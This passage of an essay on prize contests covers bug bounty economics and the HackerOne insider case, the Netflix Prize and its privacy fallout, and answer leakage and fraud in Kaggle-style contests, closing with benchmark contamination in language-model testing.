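Reproduction makes this criterion much harder to cheat on than a count of rat tails, because a hunter can't collect money for an imaginary flaw if the sponsor tries the attack. But trying it takes time, and most reports at Google don't turn up a bug in a product, according to Wang and colleagues. Google's *confirmed rate*, the share of reports that turn out to be real vulnerabilities, is therefore below half.

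### What sponsors got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounty payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties (roughly $1,160 each), and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 ($3,000 each). Bounty reports accounted for 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

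The Chrome and Firefox bounty programs produced good results for the price. Rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would cost around $500 a day, according to the study's figures as reported by Network Computing. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of bounties because it leaves out the time employees spend on triage. Bounties also can't replace a company's security team, since somebody has to check the reports and fix the flaws.

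The hunters did less well, and most of those rewarded in either programme had received only one reward. Of 82 outside researchers who reported Chrome bugs, three earned more than $80,000 over the three years. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that the top earners in another dataset found 1.17 bugs a month and earned an average of $16,544 a year. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy and has a commercial reason to make bounties look inadequate, but its figures fit the browser study. Bounties are cheap partly because much of the hunters' searching is unpaid.

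In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of paid discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme gets about a fifth as many discoveries in its 52nd week as in its first. Exceptions included Twitter, where the rate stayed almost constant.

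The decline may mean that the product is running out of flaws, or that hunters are leaving. As a hunter found more bugs in one programme, the total reward rose, but the chance of finding that many bugs fell faster. By the tenth bug, the expected payoff was about a third of what it had been for the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, so it made sense for hunters to switch programmes. In the simplest version of the statistical model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

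In the unclaimed-bounty formula, few reports in a programme's fifth year may reflect a low q more than a safe product. Maillart and colleagues recommend that sponsors recruit new hunters, draw attention to major software updates and raise rewards temporarily. They found that the number of bugs grew in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power of 1.10, so twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This supports recruiting but doesn't prove that the extra hunters caused the whole difference, since a popular product with many flaws may attract more hunters.

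Higher pay also seems to work, at least for skilled hunters. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Bugs from reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. Total confirmed bugs rose by about 37 percent, but there is weaker evidence that the new rewards caused this increase. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant increase.

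The number of new hunters joining each month hardly changed. The higher rewards appear to have attracted a small group of very productive newcomers and led established hunters to look for more valuable flaws. If Schneier's argument is applied to bounties, he was therefore too pessimistic about money. A well-known company that pays for every valid finding is more likely to be worth a professional's time than an unknown one with a single prize. The study counted only confirmed bugs, so it can't show whether the higher rewards also brought in more worthless reports.

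### Bad reports and disputed payments

To discourage false reports, platforms keep a record of each hunter's valid and invalid reports, and sponsors can restrict hunters with poor records. This works like the penalty F in the earlier model of cheating, and is also weak against new accounts. AI-written reports later made the problem of false reports much worse.

Sponsors can also run private programmes and invite only hunters they trust. This reduces the number of bad reports, but also the number of hunters. If Maillart and his colleagues are right that each hunter brings a different set of skills, a private programme will miss flaws that an open one would have found. A lack of reports is also harder to interpret, unless the sponsor knows how much work the invited hunters did.

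Hunters have a financial reason to exaggerate severity. On GoTranscript's scale, calling a flaw critical instead of high would quadruple the payment if the company accepted the label. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, includes a HackerOne report that was labelled "Critical (9–10)" but had been closed as spam. Programmes usually respond by letting reviewers set the severity and by publishing definitions with examples, so that hunters aren't paid more just for claiming a higher severity.

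A bounty sponsor has a reason to underrate flaws because, unlike the sponsor of one of Taylor's research contests, it keeps the money if it rejects a report, and it may save $1,500 by rating a critical flaw as high. Platforms are supposed to help by acting as trusted third parties. But GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells support staff to send hunters who dispute a decision back to the original report thread instead of giving them a second review. This stops hunters from asking around for a better answer, but it gives them little means of appeal.

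Paying only the first person to report a flaw stops a hunter from telling ten friends about it and making the sponsor pay eleven times. But it also means that somebody can spend weeks on a real flaw and get nothing because another hunter reported it an hour earlier. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* reports that duplicates make up 30 to 40 percent of submissions. Duplicates still have some value, since a flaw that several people find independently is probably one that an attacker could find too.

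Maillart and his colleagues attribute to Andy Ozment a theoretical proposal to start the reward low and raise it steadily until somebody reports a flaw. The rising reward would compensate hunters for harder searches, and the threat of competition would discourage them from waiting too long. But the starting reward and rate of increase are difficult to set without knowing how hard the flaws are to find or how many people are looking. Users also remain exposed while a hunter waits to report a flaw.

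### The HackerOne insider

The first-report rule also depends on keeping reports secret until the sponsor has dealt with them. According to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* (2022), a customer asked HackerOne on 22 June 2022 to investigate a report that someone using the name "rzlr" had sent outside the platform. The sender used intimidating language, and the flaw closely resembled one that a hunter had already submitted through HackerOne. Hunters often discover the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this had happened here.

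HackerOne found from its access logs that only one employee had opened every report that customers considered suspicious. That person had joined on 4 April and contacted seven customers. HackerOne also found that the employee had created a fake hunter account and collected a handful of bounties, which payment companies traced to the employee's bank account. HackerOne cut off the employee's access within 24 hours of the tip and dismissed the employee on 30 June. The Stack (2022) found a Twitter account under the name rzlr whose owner had accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims".

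Reproducing the attacks could not have exposed this fraud, because the flaws were real. The employee had learned of them by reading other people's reports in the database. The duplicate rule did prevent at least one payment. Sage, a software company, told The Stack that rzlr had approached it directly in May and that Sage had insisted on a report through HackerOne. The finding matched an old report there, and Sage paid nothing. A customer that accepted a report by email would have had to notice the match itself.

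HackerOne said it would improve its logging and employee screening and isolate data to limit the damage from another insider. It also promised to add staff to watch for insider threats and software to flag unusual access to reports, according to its statement quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022). When an online commenter complained that too many employees could see the database, HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice replied that this access had been central to the insider's daily work. HackerOne could monitor triage staff more closely, but they still had to read the reports to judge them.

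## The Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2012

In 2006, Netflix rented out DVDs by post and recommended films using a program called Cinematch, which predicted how many stars out of five a customer would give each film. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) reports that the chief executive, Reed Hastings, spent his Christmas holiday in 2005 trying to improve Cinematch and soon decided that he was out of his depth. In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could beat Cinematch by 10 percent. The contest had none of the trouble with dishonest solvers that bug bounties have had, but Netflix never used the winning program.

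### Measuring error in stars

The criterion was the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), which is roughly the size of a typical mistake. To calculate it, take the difference between each predicted rating and the real one, square the differences, average the squares, and take the square root of the average:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)² ]

Suppose a program predicts that a customer will give four films 3.5, 3, 4.5 and 3 stars, and the customer gives them 4, 2, 5 and 3. The errors are −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 0. Their squares average 0.375, so the RMSE is about 0.61 stars.

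Squaring makes large errors count for more. If a program misses all four films by half a star, its RMSE is 0.5. If it instead gets three films exactly right and misses the fourth by two stars, the errors still add up to two stars, but the RMSE is 1.

### The rules

Under the rules published by Netflix (2006), solvers could download more than 100 million ratings that over 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 titles between 1998 and 2005. Each rating came with its date. Solvers had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix withheld.

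Netflix split the hidden ratings at random into two sets and didn't tell solvers which ratings were in which. The public leaderboard showed each team's RMSE on the *quiz* set, while the *test* set decided the prize. Cinematch had scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set, so a winner needed a test score of 0.8572 or lower. Once a team appeared to have reached that score, everyone would get 30 more days to submit entries. The lowest test score would then win, with ties going to the earlier submission.

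A 10 percent improvement was hard to achieve, even though it meant reducing the error by less than a tenth of a star. A program that predicts each film's average rating has an error of 1.0540 on the quiz set, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Netflix was therefore asking solvers to improve on Cinematch by nearly as much as Cinematch had improved on simple averages.

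The original rules limited each team to one submission a week, though Sill, who joined in 2008, describes a daily limit. A winning team had to publish its method and give Netflix its source code and a licence to use it. Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year to the leading team if it had improved on the previous mark by at least 1 percent. Progress Prize winners also had to publish their methods, so rivals could build on them.

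### Matrix factorisation

The ratings covered only about 1.2 percent of the possible pairs of customer and film. The most successful way of predicting the missing ratings was *matrix factorisation*, which describes every film and every customer with a short list of numbers called factors. Each customer factor measures how much that person likes films that score highly on the matching film factor (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*).

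Suppose there are only two factors, which happen to correspond to action and romance. A film scores 1.0 for action and 0.4 for romance, and a customer has 0.8 and −0.5. The program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: (1.0 × 0.8) + (0.4 × −0.5) = 0.6. A simple version of the program adds this to the film's average rating, so if the average is 3.7 stars, it predicts 4.3 for this customer.

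The program learns the factors from the ratings. It starts with small random numbers, predicts a known rating, and shifts both lists slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times for all 100 million ratings. With 50 factors it has about 25 million numbers to learn, compared with 8.5 billion possible ratings, so it has to find patterns that many customers share. Sill found that one factor put the *American Pie* films at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other, but that the factors became much harder to interpret as their number grew.

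The method spread because a solver called Simon Funk, whose real name was Brandyn Webb, reached fourth place with it and described it in detail on his website.

### Blends of hundreds of models

The leading teams then began to combine models, because different models make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their predictions partly cancels these out. If two models each had an RMSE of 0.90 and their errors were unrelated, the average of their predictions would have an RMSE of about 0.64. Averaging real models helps much less, because they learn from the same ratings and make many of the same mistakes. The Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) report in *Netflix Recommendations* that matrix factorisation alone scored 0.8914, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a type of neural network) scored 0.8990, and a weighted mix of the two scored 0.88.

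Blending gave solvers a reason to build models that made terrible predictions on their own. Sill's favourite used only the day of the week, since customers gave films worse ratings on Mondays. It could still improve a blend if no other model in it used the day.

BellKor, a team from AT&T Research, won the first Progress Prize in 2007 with a blend of 107 models that beat Cinematch by 8.43 percent. The remaining improvement took almost two more years, and rival teams merged to pool their models. In June 2009 one of the merged teams, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the mark. About 30 of its competitors then joined together as The Ensemble and tried to overtake it before the 30 days ended.

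The winners' final blend combined about 820 sets of predictions, as Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describe. They used the quiz scores to decide how much weight each set should get, which risked an overfitted score, but they estimated that this flattered their result by less than a thousandth of a star. The final scores suggest that they were about right:

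| | Quiz RMSE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |

The winning entry was 10.09 percent better than Cinematch on the quiz set and 10.06 percent better on the test set. The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard but tied with the winners on the test set after Netflix rounded the scores to four decimal places, so the prize went to the team that had submitted first.

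Sources disagree about the time between the winning entry and The Ensemble's last entry. KDnuggets (2009) put it at about 10 minutes, and Copeland (2009), in *Box office boffo for brainiacs*, put it at 24. But according to Netflix (2009), the winning entry arrived 24 minutes before the contest closed, and Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire* reports that The Ensemble's last entry arrived with four minutes to go. The gap was therefore about 20 minutes, which is also Sill's figure.

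### What Netflix used

Netflix put two methods from the 2007 Progress Prize into service, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine, and was still using both in 2012. Amatriain and Basilico explain that Netflix first had to rework the contest versions, which could handle 100 million ratings, to handle more than 5 billion and adapt as customers added new ones.

Netflix also tested some of the newer methods from the final blend, but the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" needed to deploy them. The simple mix of two models had already achieved roughly three quarters of the winners' improvement over Cinematch. Techdirt's headline, *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, is accurate about the final blend, but people who repeat it often leave out the two methods that Netflix did adopt.

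By then the product had changed, because Netflix had launched streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. A customer who ordered a DVD chose carefully, because exchanging it took more than a day, and Netflix learned nothing while the customer watched it. A streaming customer could try several videos in an evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. The company now wanted the top of the screen to show the titles a customer was most likely to play and enjoy. Amatriain and Basilico describe accurate rating prediction as only one of many parts of that job, along with variety, freshness and the different tastes of people who share an account.

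### A good score on the wrong quantity

The contest's criterion, RMSE, was poorly matched to the task of recommending films, because it counts an error on a film that Netflix would never recommend as heavily as an error on the film at the top of the page. There is no sign that anybody cheated, and the winning score held up on hidden data.

Suppose a customer would give four films 5, 3, 2 and 2 stars. Program A predicts 4, 2, 1 and 1. Each prediction is one star too low, so its RMSE is 1. Program B predicts 3.9, 4.1, 2 and 2, which gives it a better RMSE of about 0.78. But if Netflix has room to show only one film, Program A picks the customer's favourite, while Program B picks the three-star film. Better predictions will usually lead to better recommendations, but a small gain in RMSE doesn't guarantee them.

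The hidden ratings also covered only films that customers had decided to watch and rate. According to Töscher and colleagues, the biggest discovery of the first year was that people do not choose these films at random. A recommendation program has to judge all the other films too, including ones the customer would never have picked.

Some of the improvement came from information that Netflix would not have when making a recommendation. Solvers knew the date of every rating they had to predict. Pragmatic Theory, one of the teams in the winning merger, noticed that a customer who rated dozens of films in one day had probably seen most of them long before, and that some films fared better than others when rated long after viewing. According to Sill, this helped a lot in the contest. But when Netflix recommends a film, it can't know when the customer will rate it or how many other films they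 will rate that day. This mild leak could not be detected with the test set, because its ratings were dated too. Netflix could still use the discovery to correct old ratings before working out a customer's tastes.

The criterion also did not penalize complexity. If adding 100 models reduced the error by 0.0001, a team that wanted to win had to add them. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 sets of predictions were enough to pass the 10 percent mark on the quiz set, although 11 of the 18 were themselves blends. Sill's team ended up with four levels of blending, and he worried that they might not be able to reconstruct the result for the judges. The judges had to confirm only that the code could have produced the predictions, not that Netflix could run it for millions of customers.

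Netflix could have limited each entry's running time or number of models. This would have made the winning entry easier to use, but it might also have prevented solvers from learning from blends. Pragmatic Theory eventually built a single model that scored 0.8713, as good as the 2007 blend of more than 100 models.

RMSE was a reasonable criterion in 2006 that became a worse one as Netflix's business changed, so it is also unfair to judge it entirely by what the company needed in 2012. Amatriain and Basilico say the company needed a "proxy question that was easier to evaluate and quantify". A more realistic test would have shown each program's recommendations to real customers and recorded what they rented, but Netflix could hardly have done this for thousands of teams. When the company only sent DVDs by post, star ratings were also some of the best evidence it had of what people enjoyed.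 Netflix had committed to keeping the contest open until at least October 2011 unless somebody won, and the target stayed fixed throughout.

### Whether it was worth a million dollars

Netflix thought it had done very well out of the prize. Hastings said the company was getting "Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour" (IEEE Spectrum, *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*). Netflix counted more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries, though Sill puts the number competing at 5,169. The first Progress Prize winners reported more than 2,000 hours of work for their $50,000, or at most $25 an hour. Hastings's figure was much lower because almost everyone else worked for nothing, as many bug hunters do.

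Other companies benefited too. The winners kept ownership of their work and could license it elsewhere, and anyone could use the published methods. The technology chief of an internet radio company told IEEE Spectrum that his firm had adopted some of the ideas. Koren and colleagues credit the contest with showing that matrix factorisation beats the older approach of looking for similar customers or similar films. The data set's size alone made the contest valuable to researchers, who had rarely had close to 100 million ratings to work with.

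Some claims about Netflix's gains are weaker. On the day of the award, Hastings told Copeland that the winning approach should make recommendations twice as good, which is hard to reconcile with Netflix's decision not to use it. Sill wrote in 2010 that customer loyalty had increased since Netflix adopted many of the contest's techniques, but he gave no figures, and the company was changing in many other ways.

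Even so, the prize was probably a good deal for Netflix. The two methods it adopted came from a $50,000 Progress Prize, but without the chance of winning a million dollars, far fewer people might have entered, and BellKor might not have been among them. The Progress Prizes were a very good idea because they gave Netflix working code and a published method long before the blends became too complicated to use.

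### The customers in the data

The contest also created a privacy risk for people who had never entered it. Before releasing the ratings, Netflix removed names and replaced customer numbers with random ones. It also deleted some ratings, inserted false ones and changed some dates. The company checked that these changes left Cinematch's RMSE the same to four decimal places, but it published no comparable measure of how well they protected privacy.

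Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that the protection was inadequate. An attacker first learns a few of the films a person has rated and roughly when, perhaps from reviews on the film website IMDb. The attacker then compares this list with every record in the Netflix data, giving more weight to obscure films, and accepts the best match only if it is much better than the second best. The matching record shows the person's other ratings in the data, which may reveal their politics or sexuality. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public IMDb reviews to find strong matches for a couple of users.

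A few films are enough to identify a customer because few people have rated the same combination. If one customer in a hundred has rated each of three films, and people choose their films independently, about 48 of the 480,189 customers will have rated any given pair. On average, fewer than one will have rated all three. Real tastes overlap, so the true numbers would be higher, but knowing when the films were rated narrows the search further.

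Netflix announced a second $1 million contest on the day it paid for the first. Instead of setting an accuracy target, it would pay half the prize to the leading team after six months and half to the leader after 18, so that the contest could not last for years. The new data would include customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, as well as the films they had chosen. Netflix said that nobody could link the data to a specific member, even though Narayanan and Shmatikov had already published their attack on the first data set.

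Customers sued in December 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, raised concerns. Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010. It could not recall the copies of the first data set that solvers had downloaded.

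## Leaked answers in Kaggle-style contests, 2008 to 2021

The dates in the Netflix Prize data were a mild leak. In some other contests of the same kind, a leak decided who won.

Many of these contests ran on Kaggle, a website that opened in 2010 and was bought by Google in 2017. A sponsor posts *training data* (past cases with their answers) and the test cases, and chooses the scoring formula. Solvers often discuss the data on a public forum. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) found in *Kaggle Chronicles* that public and private leaderboard scores differ by only 5 to 10 percent on average. Hidden test data therefore seem to limit overfitted scores fairly well, although solvers can sometimes work out hidden answers from the scores they receive. However, hidden test data don't protect against a leak that runs through all the data, like the file numbers in the hospital example.

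### When a feature is legitimate

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define leakage as giving a program information about the answer that it should not legitimately have. A *feature*, a fact the program uses, is legitimate only if it would be available when somebody needs the prediction. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, give the example of a program that predicts illness from days missed at work. The program will look accurate on last year's records, but an employer who wants to know in January who will fall ill in March does not yet have the absences for March.

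In the more formal version, somebody makes a prediction at time t, and the outcome becomes known later. There is no leak if every feature has the value it had at time t, unaffected by later events. A feature doesn't have to cause the outcome, as long as it is available and useful at time t.

This rule is hard to follow because organisations keep updating their records. Most of Rosset's co-authors worked at IBM, where they had tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products after the end of 2006. They wanted to use the companies' website text but had only the current versions. Some of these mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, probably because the company had already bought it. The team deleted the obvious words by hand but could not rule out subtler traces of a purchase.

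### Patient numbers and missing diagnoses

Siemens organised the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, and wanted programs that could help radiologists find breast cancer. It supplied data on suspicious spots in the X-ray images of 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. The first task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The second was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and including even one patient with cancer would disqualify the entry.

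The team that won both tasks noticed that the patients' identification numbers, which should have been meaningless, fell into groups with very different rates of cancer. These are the groups that Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, found in the training data:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
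| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to get more cancer cases. A patient's number indicated which batch she came from, and the batches had very different cancer rates.

On the first task, adding the number groups raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in the team's tests. That gain is slightly larger than the team's winning margin, 0.0933 to 0.089, so the leak may have decided the result. It certainly decided the second task. Without the patient numbers, the team's models typically made their first mistake, listing a patient with cancer, within the first 200 or so patients. Adding the numbers delayed that mistake until around patient 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients, about 970 of them from the highest number range. A hospital that numbered its patients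 differently could not have used this list-making method, and a radiologist who trusted it might have sent women with cancer home.

Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues trained a program to guess a patient's number group from the image data alone, using only spots that were not cancerous. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.865 for the lowest number group and 0.75 for the highest, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Small differences in equipment or settings probably identified the batch. Every team's program could have picked up these differences without anyone knowing, so all the reported scores were probably too high.

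The patient number was a leak if patients ended up in a group because they had cancer. But if the groups came from regions with different cancer rates, Rosset and colleagues think a program could legitimately use that information, though it would be better to give it the region directly.

Largely the same team also won the 2008 INFORMS contest, on predicting which hospital patients would catch pneumonia during their stay. To hide the answers, the organisers deleted the diagnosis code for pneumonia from the records. Some patients had no other diagnosis, so their records were left with no codes at all. In the test data, any record marked as medical but without diagnosis codes was a certain case of pneumonia. The leak alone would have scored an AUC of about 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the winning entry and 0.83 for the runner-up. A hospital could not have used it, because it existed only where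 the organisers had deleted the pneumonia code.

The INFORMS leak was easy to exploit by accident. A simple model scored 0.80 when it treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity, which forced the predicted risk to rise or fall steadily with each extra code. When the team treated each number as a separate category, the model could distinguish patients with no codes, and its score rose to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues suggest investigating any gain this large from such a small change.

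### Looking up the answers

In November 2010 Kaggle opened a nine-week contest to promote research on predicting links in social networks. Solvers received a network of 1.1 million users, with random numbers in place of names, and 8,960 extra pairs of users. Half of these pairs were real links that the organisers had removed, and half were fake. Solvers had to identify which were real. During the contest, they learned on the forum that the network came from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

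Arvind Narayanan, who had helped to identify customers in the Netflix data, joined a team that collected its own copy of the Flickr network. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein, 2011) describes how the team matched users in the contest data to users in this copy. They started with the users who had the most incoming links, because 27 of the top 30 in the contest data were also in the top 30 of their copy. For each pair of these users, they measured how much the two sets of followers overlapped, then compared the patterns in the two networks and matched ten users by eye. A program worked outwards from these ten. For each unidentified user, it checked which of that user's followers it had already matched and searched Flickr for the user with the most similar followers. It matched about 120,000 users in the first stage, 99.3 percent of them correctly.

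In its final entry, the team looked up 57 percent of the test pairs directly. For another 19 percent, it had several possible identities for at least one user, but all of them gave the same answer. It used ordinary prediction methods for the remaining 24 percent. The entry won the contest with an AUC of 0.981, ahead of 118 other teams.

The entry's link lookups were useless for link prediction, because a site suggesting new contacts can't look up links that don't exist yet. The ordinary prediction methods scored 0.881 on the pairs that the team couldn't look up, though these were unusually hard. The runners-up produced the more useful result, scoring 0.969 on the whole test without identifying anybody.

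Expedia, a travel website, ran a contest on Kaggle in 2016 to predict which group of hotels a customer would book from. The data included the distance between the customer and the hotel. Suppose the training data showed a customer in Leeds booking a group 17 hotel 1,042.37 miles away. A test record with the same city and distance would almost certainly refer to the same hotel. Solvers could also use distances from several cities to work out where the hotels were. This trick would not help Expedia recommend hotels, because it only learns the distance to the chosen hotel after the customer has chosen.

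### Working out how the data were made

Entrants in Flavours of Physics, a 2015 Kaggle contest, wrote programs to detect a rare particle decay at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody had observed the decay, so the organisers simulated the positive examples, while the negative ones came from real collisions. A program could therefore score well by learning to recognise flaws in the simulation. The organisers foresaw this and added statistical tests to reject such programs, but solvers found ways to pass the tests while still exploiting the flaws, and a perfect score was possible. A program that relied entirely on those flaws would reject every real collision, including any that contained the decay.

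The 2021 ventilator contest had a similar problem. Google's AI researchers wanted a realistic simulated lung that engineers could use to develop better ventilator controllers. Solvers received recorded valve settings and had to predict the air pressure at each moment. But the controller that produced the recordings had set the valve partly according to the gap between the target and actual pressure. If a controller opens the valve by two units for each unit of missing pressure, and the valve is at 10 when the target is 20, the pressure must be 15. The real formula was more complicated, but the leaders recovered it for many of the recorded breaths and used it to calculate the pressure from the valve settings.

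*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of reverse engineering among the leaks that have occurred in Kaggle contests. In the ventilator contest, it defeated the purpose of the simulated lung, because a new controller would set the valve by a different formula and working backwards through the old one would give the wrong pressure. The leaders' ordinary prediction models, which they used where the calculation failed, would have been more helpful.

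### The PetFinder fraud

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a 2019 contest to predict how quickly a pet would find a home. It wanted to learn what made a pet's profile appealing and to build the winning methods into a tool for shelters. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize.

Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian student who had come sixth while still at school, volunteered to help PetFinder.my deploy the winning programs. Nine months after the contest closed, he discovered that BestPetting's program contained answers to the test. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had probably collected them from Kaggle's or PetFinder.my's website. The team then encoded the answers and spread the decoding steps over many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program used a stolen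 answer for only one pet in ten, because a perfect result would have looked suspicious.

Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers, the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, but correcting a tenth of the predictions of a program that scores 0.43 should raise its score to only about 0.48. Either the winning score was much lower or the program used far more of the answers.

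Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, whom it considered mainly responsible. He lost his title of Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank, and his job at H2O.ai, a software company that advertised the Grandmasters on its staff. He apologised on the team's behalf and said he intended to return the prize money. PetFinder.my's founder blamed greed, but Pleskov said his motive was to become number one in Kaggle's rankings.

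The penalty was much larger than the prize, but it could not deter somebody who expected to escape detection, and BestPetting nearly did. Minixhofer said that, as far as he knew, he was the only volunteer who had kept working. Progress was slow partly because the contest's criterion was somewhat misaimed, even without the fraud. PetFinder.my wanted to improve profiles, and a program that predicts how quickly a pet will find a home does not directly show how to do that.

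### Whether using a leak is fair play

BestPetting plainly committed fraud by taking answers it was not supposed to have and disguising them in its code. The KDD Cup winners used a patient number that the organisers had given to everyone, and they published what they had done. Narayanan's team came closer to cheating because it collected outside data to identify users whom the organisers had tried to hide. But once it had a clear lead, it told the organisers and offered to withdraw. The organisers found the method acceptable and noted that it was new.

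Rosset and colleagues defend using leaks on the grounds that finding them is essential to good data analysis. Before buying a prediction method, companies often test it on their old records, and a leak in such a trial can lead them to buy one that won't work. A ban on deliberate use would also be unfair to careful solvers. In the INFORMS contest, a solver who never examined the missing codes could have benefited from them unknowingly, while one who noticed the problem would have had to give up the advantage.

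When solvers exploit a leak, the sponsor pays for a program that is less useful than its score suggests, and a team with a better method may lose. Narayanan and colleagues admit that identifying the users undermined the aim of the contest they entered. The prize also gives solvers a reason to keep a leak secret until the deadline, when it is too late for the sponsor to correct the data.

Using data the sponsor supplied seems fair if the rules allow it and the solver discloses it. But it would be better if solvers reported leaks during the contest. A sponsor could encourage this by paying a small bounty to the first team that reports one, as software companies do for security flaws.

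### Repairs and their gaps

Removing every leak from the data is very hard, and in the INFORMS contest the cleaning itself created the leak. In 2021, the organisers of a Kaggle contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial civilisations made the same mistake as the clerk in the hypothetical hospital. They processed the files in order of their answers and left the original times on them, which gave the answers away. They also added artificial signals to real radio recordings and carefully matched the averages, but their code stored the artificial signals with fewer digits than the real ones, and the tiny rounding differences were enough to tell them apart. Sculley and colleagues also describe a contest in which the organisers caused a leak by shuffling two sets of data in the same way.

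Another repair is to split the data by time, so that programs are trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) recommends keeping the data a program may learn from separate from what it has to predict. This stops a program from using next month's records to predict this month's outcome. But a sponsor whose database stores only the latest version of each record may not be able to reconstruct what it knew at an earlier date.

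In a *code competition*, solvers submit their programs, and Kaggle runs them on hidden test cases on a computer without internet access. Nobody can study the test cases by hand or look up the answers while the program is running. If the 2011 contest had worked this way with hidden test pairs, Narayanan's team could not have searched for particular pairs, though it could still have included its copy of Flickr in the program. BestPetting's program contained the answers, so blocking internet access would not have stopped it. A code competition also can't stop a program from using a pattern such as the patient numbers if the hidden data contain it too.

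The strongest protection is to score programs on events that have not happened yet, because there are no answers to leak. In a contest for the trading firm Optiver, solvers had to stop submitting before the final test began. Kaggle then ran their programs on new market data to predict the closing prices of hundreds of shares. The public scores had become almost perfect by the end of the first phase, but the private scores improved only slightly. In CAFA 5, a 2023 contest with 1,625 teams, solvers predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had published the answers, although a laboratory with unpublished results could have had an advantage.

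Scoring on future data takes longer and makes the results depend more on luck. In a contest to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected sales to rise in June, as they had in earlier years. Sales did not rise in June 2016, and these teams dropped down the ranking. A ranking based on one month may depend as much on that month's conditions as on the quality of the programs. Waiting for new data also doesn't remove a leak if the sponsor prepares that data in the same faulty way.

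Finally, the sponsor can inspect the winners' code, as Netflix did. This would catch a team that looked up all its answers, but Narayanan and colleagues point out that it would be much less effective against a team that used stolen answers to close a small gap. The team could train an otherwise normal program on the test cases, which would hide the stolen information among thousands or millions of learned numbers, and an inspector might find nothing odd in the code.

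Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make all winning code public. The rules required winners to license their code as open source, but not to publish it. Publication would give rival teams, who know the data well and have a reason to look for cheating, a chance to find it before a sponsor tries to use the program. But Minixhofer's claim that publication would prevent frauds like BestPetting's is too strong, because that team had disguised its code so well.

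### Contests as tests of AI models

Despite these failures, Sculley and colleagues argue that well-run contests are the best available protection against leakage when testing generative AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Almost all of these researchers worked at Kaggle, including Will Cukierski, who had been on the runner-up team in the 2011 contest.

Sculley and colleagues observe that language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, so a model that passes an exam may have acquired the skill or may have seen the questions during training. Every major language model that Kaggle had tested had learned the contents of its standard test sets in detail, which is a problem for anyone who replays old contests to test AI agents. They therefore suggest treating a test as leaked as soon as somebody shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet.

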